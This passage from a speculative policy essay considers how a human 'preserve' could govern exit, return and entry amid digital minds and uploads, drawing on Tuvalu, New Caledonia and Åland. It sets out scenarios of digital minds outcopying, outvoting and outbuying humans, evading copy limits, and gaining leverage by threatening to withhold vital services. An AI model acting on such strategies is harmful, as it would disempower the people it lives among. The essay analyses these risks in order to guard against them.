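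Sekatskaya's proposal could also make a settler difficult to remove. If a digital mind has an inalienable right to its computer and the computer sits in the brother's village, the residents can't simply unplug it. Alexander and Simon offer a way around this by distinguishing between destroying a mind and suspending it with its memory intact, which they argue restricts its liberty without ending its existence. States already restrict liberty through quarantine and detention, subject to fair procedures, so a preserve might likewise suspend a settler whose permission had expired and send it home. Unlike a human in detention, the suspended mind would lose none of its lifetime, though it might lose friends in the meantime.

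### Numbers

Each of these applicants might deserve to enter, but the residents could still lose the preserve by admitting them all. Suppose 10 million humans live there, and n digital minds enter. If the newcomers' number doubles every year and the human population stays level, they match the humans after

log₂(10,000,000 / n) years

| Digital minds admitted at the start | If they double every year | If they double every month |
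|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 years | 23 months |
| 1,000 | 13 years | 13 months |
| 100,000 | 7 years | 7 months |

If digital minds doubled in number every year by copying themselves, admitting one instead of a thousand would delay their reaching 10 million by only ten years. If the preserve admitted 100,000 a year and none of them copied themselves, they would take a century to reach that number. A generous annual quota without copying would therefore be much safer than admitting a single mind that could copy itself freely.

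Shulman and Bostrom note that a copy of a digital mind is a complete adult mind from the start, and that copying can continue for as long as each new mind earns enough to pay for its hardware. Human immigrants have children much more slowly, and those children grow up among the neighbours. The supply of electricity might not stop the copying. If engineers learned to run a mind on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, a single power station could supply the 200 megawatts needed for ten million minds. Present computers are far less efficient, so electricity might be a much tighter limit in the early years.

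The number of digital minds in a human preserve may do little harm by itself. Ten million minds running in a warehouse wouldn't crowd the beaches or fill the schools. They become a danger when each can vote, or when together they can buy what the human residents need.

### Votes

Digital minds could decide an election long before they were a majority. If seven million humans vote and split 52 to 48, the winning side leads by 280,000. A slightly larger bloc of digital minds that all voted for the losing side would reverse the result. If a thousand entrants doubled in number every year, they would have that many votes after a little more than eight years, about five years before they matched the human population.

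MacAskill and Moorhouse see a dilemma in giving digital beings the vote. If digital beings have moral standing, it seems that they should have political representation. But if every running copy has one vote, most power goes to whoever copies fastest. A candidate who owns a data centre could make 300,000 copies of her most loyal supporter a month before an election, and every copy would sincerely believe in her without being bribed. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a state might treat minds created by illegal mass copying differently from similar minds with another history, partly to remove the incentive to create them.

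A preserve could admit digital minds and never let them vote, but there is a moral objection to doing so. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a country which keeps permanent guest workers without offering them citizenship is like a family with live-in servants, which is bound to be a small tyranny. Bostrom and Shulman say that the most important purpose of their non-discrimination principles is to stop digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste. Settlers who have lived under the preserve's laws for twenty years have much more reason to demand a vote than visitors who go home after a month. Refusing to let digital minds settle may therefore be fairer to them than letting them settle as permanent inferiors.

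### Property

Purchase can swamp the preserve even if the newcomers never copy themselves or vote. Suppose a thousand investors enter with 0.1% of the preserve's wealth. Their wealth doubles every year, and everyone else's grows by 2%. After t years the two are equal when

0.001 × 2ᵗ = 0.999 × 1.02ᵗ

which gives a little over ten years. The warning would come late. After five years the investors would own about 3% of the total, and after ten years about 46%. There would still be only a thousand of them.

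Buying the houses could take longer, since even a very rich bidder can buy only what is for sale. If 2% of the homes humans still owned came onto the market each year and digital minds bought every one, humans would still own half the homes they started with after 34 years. But high offers would persuade more people to sell. The brother's neighbour might refuse 20% above the usual price but accept ten times the usual price. Once a few such sales had raised prices across the district, young couples would be unable to afford to buy there, and landlords would have a reason to sell homes their tenants were still living in.

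If digital minds bought up the land in a human preserve, it wouldn't look like a conquest, because the sellers would become rich. Each seller could move to another street in the preserve, until digital minds had bought the land there too. They could do this as easily from outside the preserve as from within it, so a preserve could lose its land even if it carefully controlled who lived there.

Doubling every year is a severe assumption. The investors couldn't sustain it in an economy growing by 2%, so most of the money would have to come from digital society. The danger therefore depends on how freely outside wealth can cross the border.

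### Daily dependence

Residents could also lose control through services they choose for good reasons. Suppose digital surgeons outside the preserve operate through robots in its hospital and make fewer mistakes than any human. Every patient prefers them, so medical students see that they won't have patients and train for something else. If human surgeons work for forty years and retire at a steady rate without being replaced, half are gone after twenty years and all after forty. By then the digital surgeons could obtain almost anything from the council by threatening to stop work.

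Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and colleagues describe this process for whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems can do these things better, humans may voluntarily hand over one function after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition could force the change whether or not it makes people better off in the end. A firm that kept its human managers would lose customers to one that replaced them with AI.

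The preserve might escape some of this pressure if its firms didn't compete with digital ones, but the pressure would return whenever a resident compared her doctor with the one outside. The argument also applies if the surgeon is a machine with no interests rather than a digital mind. Such a machine would make human surgeons just as scarce, and although it wouldn't make demands of its own, its owner might.

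Dependence is the hardest kind of digital influence to prevent because residents of a preserve can come to rely on digital minds that never enter it. The Amish limit technology that they think would weaken their community, and they accept the inconvenience. To limit their dependence, the residents of a preserve might have to accept more deaths during surgery, or pay students to learn operations that they would rarely perform.

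### How powerful newcomers might treat humans

If digital minds came to dominate the preserve, they could harm humans without hating them. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, one human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds, so the energy that keeps 10 million people alive could keep 1.2 billion digital minds alive. A digital voter with ordinary human values might conclude from those figures that the land should gradually pass to digital minds as the last humans died. Many humans would reason similarly about an expensive hospital that treated one patient while hundreds waited outside.

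Other ordinary values would give digital minds reasons to treat the humans well. Some uploads would have parents and brothers among the humans. Minds that began as AI systems might feel grateful to the people who made them, or might value humans as people value an ancient forest. They might also obey the preserve's laws out of a general respect for law, much as large countries usually leave weak neighbours alone.

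How far the kindness of digital minds protects humans probably depends on how much those minds must give up. A digital society with the resources of many stars would lose almost nothing by leaving one small preserve to humans. Digital minds that moved into the preserve would share its power grid and limited land with the residents, and would see every day how much of both humans use. It is easier to be generous from a distance, which is an argument for keeping the border even if the digital minds are kind.

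### Why the preserve might not be swamped

Most digital minds that enter human domains may be too poor to buy anything, let alone a house, because copying could push their wages down to the cost of their hardware. If another copy will do the same work for the price of its electricity, a digital surgeon can't charge much more. It would also struggle to organise a strike, because its employer could copy a surgeon who was willing to work.

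Poverty would slow swamping by purchase but not prevent it, because some digital minds could still grow rich, such as those that owned scarce hardware or held the exclusive right to copy a rare skill. The example above needed only a thousand investors. Poverty also wouldn't stop digital minds from voting, and it would give many more of them a reason to seek asylum or public support.

Digital minds may also have little interest in entering the human preserve. Many of them would find conversation with humans painfully slow, and without bodies they would have little use for houses, gardens or beaches. The land isn't especially valuable either. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so far more energy is available in space, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many materials scarce on Earth are far more plentiful in asteroids and on other planets.

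Most digital minds will probably stay out of human domains, but digital society could be so large that even a small minority would mean many applicants. If it contained a trillion minds and one in a million wanted to live among humans, a million would apply. They might be unusually fond of humans, which would make them better neighbours, or they might apply because every other place had refused them.

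### The law in 2026

Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, so a digital mind that bids on a house there can't own it in its own name. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that had enacted or introduced such measures by the end of June. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri had bills pending. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the Tennessee bill, which excludes AI from the state's definition of a "natural person", was awaiting the governor's signature in April.

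The sponsors are mostly worried about present-day software. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, explains that the Ohio sponsor wants to stop people and companies from blaming an AI for what they do with it. That aim is reasonable but has little to do with whether a future mind should be allowed to live somewhere.

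Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would nevertheless affect every applicant in this section. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* adds that the bill would deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners. The bill's definition of AI covers software or machines that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", including learning and problem solving, so an upload would probably qualify. If the woman uploaded destructively in Ohio under this law, she might be unable to keep her house or stay married, and her brother might inherit her property while she continued as an upload.

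The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group best known for seeking legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June. States Newsroom's *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, by the directors of the research group Alexander and Simon are affiliated with, objects that the Ohio bill would decide by statute whether beings of metal and silicon can have feelings. The Regulatory Review proposes a milder change, suggesting that legislatures could make the bans expire after ten years unless renewed, or require a review if a scientific body found that the evidence had changed.

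The bidder may be able to get around these bans by buying through a company. Companies are already legal persons that can own houses, and a digital mind might direct one through a human owner. Alexander and Simon stress that a corporate person exists only because the state created it, and that the state may dissolve it. A natural person, such as a human, has fundamental rights that no state can revoke. A preserve that let the bidder buy through a company could therefore end the arrangement later, but recognising the bidder as a natural person would be very hard to undo.

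The state bans would be a poor model for a preserve because many of them depend on a claim about what AI is. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If that happened, a law that excluded the bidder because it had no feelings would lose its justification. Residents could still justify excluding a bidder with feelings on the grounds that it could copy itself or outbid a whole village.

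## Rules that limit the flow in each direction

Residents who fear that the bidder will copy itself could limit copying and still let it visit. If they fear that too many people will leave, they could pay people to stay without confining anyone. Narrow rules like these restrict freedom less than a closed border, but most need some help from digital society, and several would be easy to evade.

### Waiting periods and trial stays

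Under a waiting period, the woman would register her wish to upload and confirm it some weeks later, or sooner if she is dying. If she is a teacher, the wait also gives the preserve time to find a new one. But she could say she was visiting a friend outside and go straight to a clinic, so the rule works only if clinics in digital society ask for proof that she has waited.

The preserve should probably keep the register private, since news of a few sign-ups could panic the neighbours into leaving too.

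A trial-stay rule would require a resident to live in digital society for perhaps six months before uploading. She would find out how people there treat newcomers and how much she missed home. But she would still be a biological human, so she would learn very little about life as an upload. Residents with small children or sick parents would find six months away much harder than single people would, and the rule could unintentionally trap them in the preserve.

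### A yearly cap: Tuvalu and Australia

A yearly cap on departures keeps too many people from leaving in one bad decade and forcing schools and hospitals to close. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of low atolls facing rising seas, has something close to one. Its treaty with Australia, the Falepili Union, took effect on 28 August 2024, according to *Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union treaty*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). Australia offers Tuvaluans up to 280 permanent visas a year by lottery. Under the terms in DFAT's *Explanatory memorandum*, the winners keep their Tuvaluan citizenship and can travel back and forth freely, and the two governments can change the number of visas each year.

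The first ballot ran from 16 June to 18 July 2025 and cost A$25 to enter. Devpolicy Blog's *The first Falepili Union visa ballot* (2025) reports 8,750 registrations, while Tuvalu had 10,643 residents at its 2022 census. The registration figure includes family members, according to AMES News. A reader's comment under the Devpolicy article says that many couples registered separately with the same children, and that Tuvaluans living in New Zealand were also interested. Devpolicy Blog's *Mobility provisions in recent Australia-Pacific bilateral agreements* (2026) warns against treating a registration as a decision to leave, since registering was cheap and a winner may hold the visa without using it.

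The first arrivals reached Australia by December 2025. Reuters' *First climate migrants arrive in Australia from sinking Tuvalu in South Pacific* (2025) mentions a dentist, a trainee pastor and Tuvalu's first female forklift driver among those selected. Devpolicy Blog's *PEV perseverance pays* (2026) reported in March that Australia had granted 220 of the 280 visas. A second ballot for another 280 places closed on 1 June 2026, according to Legit.ng's *Australia treaty pathway*. It is too early to know how many migrants will go home.

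In SBS News' *Thousands applied for this world-first visa* (2026), the Australian minister Pat Conroy argues that without the visa lottery, the best-qualified Tuvaluans would get the visas first and Tuvalu would lose its skilled people. A preserve could use a lottery to prevent the kind of loss that the kibbutzim suffered. But Yvonne Su, a researcher quoted in the same report, objects to leaving protection from climate change to chance. Her objection would be stronger in a preserve where a dying resident needed to upload that year and lost the draw.

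Tuvalu doesn't stop anyone from leaving. Australia limits how many people it admits, which international law treats very differently from a country stopping its own citizens from leaving. Digital society could set a similar limit at the preserve's request. However, Australia has a single immigration department, while digital society might have thousands of communities, and the cap would fail if even one of them admitted everyone. Even Tuvaluans have other routes, and AMES News reports an estimate that nearly 4% of them could emigrate each year once other Pacific visas are included.

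A fixed cap also becomes harsher for the country as its population shrinks. The 280 people allowed each year are about 2.6% of Tuvalu's residents, but they would be 5.6% of a population of 5,000. A preserve would do better to set its cap as a percentage. Because the Australian visa doesn't expire if the winner stays at home, the cap limits how many permits are issued each year, not how many people leave. After twenty years there could be 5,600 permits, enough for more than half of today's residents to leave at once. I still think a lasting permit would be an advantage for a preserve, since people who know they can leave later have less reason to hurry.

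### Charging people who leave and paying people who stay

An exit tax repays a community for losing someone it helped to train, such as a surgeon. In the 1970s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed that rich countries levy an extra tax on the incomes of skilled immigrants from poor countries, perhaps for ten years, and pass the money on for development. No rich country adopted the plan. The destination would have to collect the tax, so a preserve would again need help from digital society.

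From August 1972, the Soviet Union demanded that emigrants with higher education repay the cost of their schooling before they left. The fee could amount to many years' salary, and it fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel. The government stopped collecting it within about a year, after protests abroad and threats from the US Congress to withhold trade benefits.

Both schemes assume that graduates owe something for their education. Under Bhagwati's tax, a poor graduate can leave first and pay out of what she later earns, whereas the Soviet fee prevents her from leaving at all. A preserve that wants repayment without confining people should therefore tax emigrants' later income.

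Taxing uploads would be more complicated. If an upload's wages barely cover its hardware, a 10% tax could shut it down, so the law would have to exempt low earners. An upload might also refuse to pay by arguing that the woman who owed the money died in the scanner. The preserve could reply that an upload that denies being her can't claim her right of return, but this wouldn't deter one that never wants to come back. Moravec's severance pay avoids the need to collect money from leavers, since they are the ones who receive it. However, the people who stay would bear the cost, and a generous payment would encourage more people to leave.

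Paying people to stay restricts nobody's movement. Suppose the school on the brother's street costs 1.2 million a year to run, whatever its size. That is 15,000 per pupil with eighty pupils and 20,000 with sixty. At sixty pupils, a subsidy of 300,000 would keep the cost per pupil at 15,000 and might prevent the next few families from leaving. Norway has used a related method since 1990, writing off part of the student debt of people who live and work in its far north. Graduates get the benefit gradually, so they can't collect it all and leave immediately. The Falepili Union also commits both governments to helping Tuvaluans remain in their homes "with safety and dignity", according to DFAT's *Treaty text Falepili Union*.

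Subsidies such as school funding cannot match the appeal of an extra thousand years of life, and if digital society pays for them, the preserve becomes dependent on it.

### A population floor

A population floor leaves exit unrestricted until the preserve shrinks to a certain size, then limits it. For example, if the floor is 5 million, then below that number only as many people may leave as are born or arrive. The rule would protect things that need a large population, such as specialist hospitals or a wide choice of partners.

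Restricting exit once the population falls to 5 million could also cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. When 5.2 million people remain, everyone can see that only 200,000 more can leave freely. Anyone who might want to upload one day then has a reason to go now. American regulators had a similar problem with money-market funds, which could suspend withdrawals if their liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020 investors seem to have withdrawn money fastest from funds close to that threshold, and the regulators abolished the link between the threshold and suspensions in 2023.

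Slowing exit gradually, rather than at a sudden threshold, would weaken the incentive to rush. But it would still restrict the residents who happened to be young when the population got low, because of departures that were not their fault. The preserve could instead raise its subsidies automatically when the population falls below the floor. That would give people a reason to stay as others leave, and nobody would gain by leaving early.

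### Coming back

A guaranteed right of return lets the preserve regain people, but it also burdens residents, because returners need homes and doctors. The guarantee may achieve little without practical help. When Australia and Tuvalu were preparing their treaty, Taukiei Kitara asked for measures to encourage people to come back and said that nobody should treat the treaty as a "one-way exit strategy", according to the Kaldor Centre (2024), a refugee law centre in Sydney.

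People are also more likely to go home if they can leave again. The sociologist Douglas Massey and his colleagues found that when the United States tightened its border with Mexico, many migrants who would once have gone home stayed, because crossing again had become expensive and dangerous. A preserve that made returners wait ten years before leaving again might keep a few longer, but fewer people would probably return.

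The preserve could stop copies from abusing the guarantee of return by promising one place for each person who left and letting that person's copies decide among themselves who takes it. The copies who don't get the place might have a real grievance if every copy remembers living there equally well.

A time limit on the right to return would keep the preserve from owing places to people who left centuries ago. In Åland, a Swedish-speaking group of islands in Finland, the right of domicile, a kind of regional citizenship, lapses after someone has lived elsewhere for more than five years. A Finnish citizen can still move back, but has to qualify for the right again. If the preserve's limit counted a fast upload's own time, the right could lapse before relatives had finished clearing out the upload's old house. A limit in calendar time is therefore fairer to the family, even if it readmits someone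 who has changed a great deal within five calendar years. The upload could evade the limit by visiting for a weekend every four years, unless the law required a longer stay.

The preserve could also readmit people only in human bodies. This would keep them from copying themselves or thinking much faster than their neighbours. But people who had uploaded destructively couldn't return until someone found a way to write an upload's memories into a living brain. Even then, a body might contain a hidden computer or be controlled by radio by a mind outside the preserve, so border officers would have to scan everyone who came home, including people who had never uploaded.

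### Visits, and limits on copying

If the preserve allowed visits but not settlement, the woman's upload could come to dinner but could not live there or vote. This would mainly hurt families who want more than visits, and digital minds that have nowhere else to go. If the preserve issued a separate visa to each visitor, a mind could easily evade the limit by sending a new copy each month, and each copy could truthfully declare that it had never been there. The preserve would have to count visits by all copies of the same mind together.

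Short visits can still change how people think. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people might deal with extremely persuasive AIs only through special interfaces, or with a "guardian" AI that helps protect them. A guardian would be awkward between a brother and sister, but it makes more sense when dealing with strangers who want to sell something or win an election.

If a digital mind settles in the preserve, its permit could cover only one running copy, plus an inactive backup in case of accidents. This rule prevents copies from swamping the preserve, and it takes away a freedom that humans never had. But a digital mind may see copying as its only way to have a family, so the preserve could allow an occasional copy, at roughly the rate humans have children.

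Secret copies would be hard to find without searching private computers. A settler could also copy itself outside the preserve, which does no harm unless the copies enter. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that without limits on copying, a society that guarantees everyone an income would soon be unable to pay for it.

### Residence without a vote: New Caledonia

A preserve could also let digital minds settle without letting them vote in its elections. France has tried a version of this with humans in New Caledonia, a Pacific territory it colonised in 1853, where the indigenous Kanak people feared that newcomers would outvote them. In the Nouméa Accord of 5 May 1998, France, the main independence movement and the main loyalist party agreed on a framework for the next 20 years. According to a case file in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, France had to amend its constitution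 to restrict the local electorate, because the restriction departed from the principle of equal political rights.

A 1999 law required ten years' residence to vote in elections for the territory's assemblies. A French citizen named Py, who had not lived there long enough, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Py v. France* (2005), the court found no violation, relying on an article of the human rights convention that allows for local requirements in overseas territories. It took into account the territory's violent history and the worry that recent arrivals with weak ties could sway its elections.

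A rule that lets newcomers vote after ten years restricts each of them only temporarily. In 2007, France made the restriction permanent for most newcomers to New Caledonia through a constitutional amendment that, as Kappé explains, "froze" the electorate. Only people who had settled there before 1998 and their descendants could vote. The freeze eventually excluded adults who had been born in New Caledonia and had never lived anywhere else.

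An attempt in 2024 to admit more recent residents to New Caledonia's electoral roll set off riots that killed 14 people and caused more than €2 billion of damage (AFP, *Nouvelle-Calédonie*, 2026). In 2026 the French parliament passed a smaller reform that added 10,575 people born in the territory. The Constitutional Council upheld it on 28 May (Decloitre, *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll*, 2026). Parliament rejected an amendment to include about 1,700 spouses of qualified voters. The Kanak member of parliament Emmanuel Tjibaou objected that nobody could change the roll without the consent of the colonised people.

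The election on 28 June gave no side a majority. According to Decloitre's *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia's provincial elections* (2026), the loyalists won 24 of the 54 seats in the territory's congress, three pro-independence groups won 26 in total, and a centrist party won the other 4. The restricted electorate helps explain why the Kanak parties remain strong, as does the distribution of seats, which favours the two provinces they lead. Paris had hoped for a wider agreement by the end of the year, but Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reported on 25 November that talks would not resume before the end of the presidential term, though the minister was proposing further changes to the law on the territory's institutions.

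The analogy with a preserve is imperfect, because the Kanak had lost control of their country to the state that was now restricting its own citizens' votes, and human settlers can't copy themselves. But the freeze shows the danger of permanently denying votes to settlers' descendants, which would leave a preserve with adults who have no other home and no say in how it is run. A long residence requirement avoids this, but copies shouldn't inherit the original's years of residence. If they did, a digital mind that had lived in the preserve for ten years could make a thousand copies of itself, and each could vote immediately.

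### Land and the right of domicile: Åland

Åland restricts both votes and land, with much less conflict. About 30,000 people live there. Children receive the right of domicile from a parent who has it, and newcomers can apply after five years if they are Finnish citizens and speak adequate Swedish. Residents without this right can't vote for the islands' parliament and need permission to buy land or run certain businesses. Companies also need permission to buy land, so buying through one doesn't avoid the requirement.

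Åland's population has grown from about 21,000 in 1970 to more than 30,000, and Swedish is still the first language of more than four-fifths of residents. The rule isn't the only reason, because Swedish is also the language of the islands' schools and government, and Sweden is a short ferry ride away. But Åland shows that a small community can restrict land ownership and voting for decades and still let outsiders become full members if they learn the language and wait.

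In a preserve, a ban on land purchase would stop a digital mind from buying a house, but an owner who wanted to sell would lose money, perhaps a great deal if the digital mind had offered ten times the usual price. The digital mind might then try a long lease, a human who buys on its behalf, or a mortgage so large that the nominal owner has to obey the lender. To be effective, the law would have to cover control of the land as well as its title. Åland has mostly had to restrain buyers about as rich as its own people, and nobody knows whether its rules would work against bidders who could offer every official a fortune.

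### One vote among many copies

For settlers who get the vote, the essay *3. Uploading* proposes one vote per original biological individual. An upload inherits its original's vote and shares it with any copies it makes, and with the original if she is still alive. People remain free to copy themselves, but they gain no extra votes by doing so.

Versions of a person who share one vote need a rule for casting it. Suppose a biological woman stays in the preserve and ten copies of her live outside. If each of the eleven gets an equal fraction, a six-to-five split adds 6/11 of a vote to one side and 5/11 to the other. If the majority decides, the whole vote goes to the side that six of them chose. Under either rule, the woman would lose most of her influence in the preserve if her copies could take part. It would be fairer to share the vote in each place only among the versions that live there.

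The shared vote is much less helpful for minds that began as AI systems, since they have no biological original. The preserve could count all copies of the same first mind as one voter, but a company could get around this by building a thousand slightly different minds that all support its candidate. A shared vote would also be hard to justify for two copies that had lived apart for fifty years, with different jobs and friends. The rule is a good one for recent copies of humans, but for other digital minds the preserve would also need limits on who may settle and how long they must wait to vote.

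### Four packages compared

These rules can work against one another. For example, a preserve that lets people leave freely but refuses to take them back loses the benefit of its generous exit rule. The table compares four combinations.

| Package | Individual freedom | Risk of emptying | Risk of swamping | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed both ways | Lowest: residents can't leave and relatives can't enter | Low, unless births are too few | Low, apart from dependence on outside services | The law can change, but people who died waiting can't be compensated |
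| Free exit without return | Residents can leave, but only once | High over time | Low | Lowest for people who leave |
| Free exit and return, restricted entry | High for residents and leavers; lower for digital strangers and people selling land | Moderate: depends on births and on how many return | Low if limits on land, votes and copying hold | Highest, if return is physically possible |
| Open both ways | Highest at first | High: digital arrivals don't replace biological residents | Highest | Low once newcomers own the land or hold most votes |

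Free exit and return with restricted entry does best overall, but much of its advantage depends on technology. If uploads can't get human bodies and the preserve won't admit them in any other form, this package is the same for the woman as free exit without return. A preserve that chose it in good faith would have to let at least some uploads live there as uploads, probably one copy of each, at human speed.

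A right of return could also increase departures. People who would never risk a permanent move might try a reversible one, and some of them would not come back. The package keeps the preserve from emptying only if enough emigrants return to offset the added departures.

Restricting entry is also easier to reverse, because residents can admit more newcomers later, while newcomers who already have votes are unlikely to give them up. But loosening the restrictions can still be dangerous. In New Caledonia, widening the electorate was a simple change on paper, yet people died in the conflict over it.

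### Who would keep the rules

All of these rules work only if somebody can enforce them. If digital society became far stronger than the preserve, it could ignore the land law, admit everyone who wanted to upload, or send a million settlers.

Åland offers some hope that a stronger party will keep its word. Finland has nearly two hundred times as many people, and it has respected the islands' autonomy for about a century. It can't change the law on autonomy unless Åland's parliament agrees. The League of Nations settled the islands' status in 1921, Sweden has always taken an interest in them, and Finland's terms of entry to the European Union protect their limits on land ownership. But Finland gives up very little by keeping its promise, and it needs the good opinion of its neighbours, while a digital society might have no neighbours whose opinion mattered.

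New Caledonia's protection was in the French constitution, but both chambers of the French parliament voted to loosen it in 2024. Riots then stopped the reform before its final stage. Residents of a preserve might have no comparable way to impose consequences for a broken promise.

The Falepili Union is a poor model for enforcement. It keeps disputes out of court, lets either side suspend its obligations during a dispute, and lets either side withdraw with twelve months' notice. Tuvalu also needs Australia's agreement for any security arrangement with another country. If a preserve signed similar terms, digital society could end the bargain in a year, and the preserve could not turn to another protector without digital society's consent. A weak party needs a long notice period, an outside judge and the freedom to find other allies.

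The treaty has a clause worth copying, in which Australia recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state even if the sea rises over it. Digital society could promise that the preserve would keep its land and legal standing even if its last resident left, so that people who wanted to live as biological humans again would have somewhere to go.

Treaty bots, the AI enforcers that Bostrom and Shulman suggest, might make such promises harder to break. They could also apply rules that need judgement, such as whether a returning upload is still close enough to the woman who left. But a bot has to stay strong enough to enforce the treaty. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to the resources of space could quickly dwarf one without it, and that coercion may become easy once the larger society dominates. If digital society doubled in strength every year, it would be about a million times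 stronger after twenty years. A bot with a fixed budget would be too weak long before then, so the treaty would have to give it a share of digital society's growth.

A bot that strong would itself be dangerous. *3. Uploading* argues that people and greatly enhanced uploads could share a society only under a legal system run by an AI that is at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload and properly aligned, meaning that it wants what is good for the people it governs. The preserve's residents could not reliably check whether it was aligned. Bostrom and Shulman note that exact copies of a committed enforcer could uphold tyranny as well as minority rights.

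Even an enforcer that follows the rules perfectly might preserve a mistake in them. The founders would be writing rules about uploads before they had met many, and could easily get the time limits or the definition of a human wrong. New Caledonia's voting limits began as a "transitory" measure, but more than 25 years later they still excluded people born there (RNZ, 2025). If a treaty bot had enforced the original text, the 2026 reform might have been impossible.

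If every rule expired after fifty years, digital society could wait and then refuse to renew the ones that protected humans. But if every rule lasted until both sides agreed to change it, either side could keep a bad one in force. The founders could instead let limits on the residents' own freedom, such as waiting periods and exit taxes, expire unless the residents renewed them. The ban on outsiders buying land could continue until the residents voted to lift it. Only residents would vote, and they would first have enough time to hear from people who had lived on both sides.
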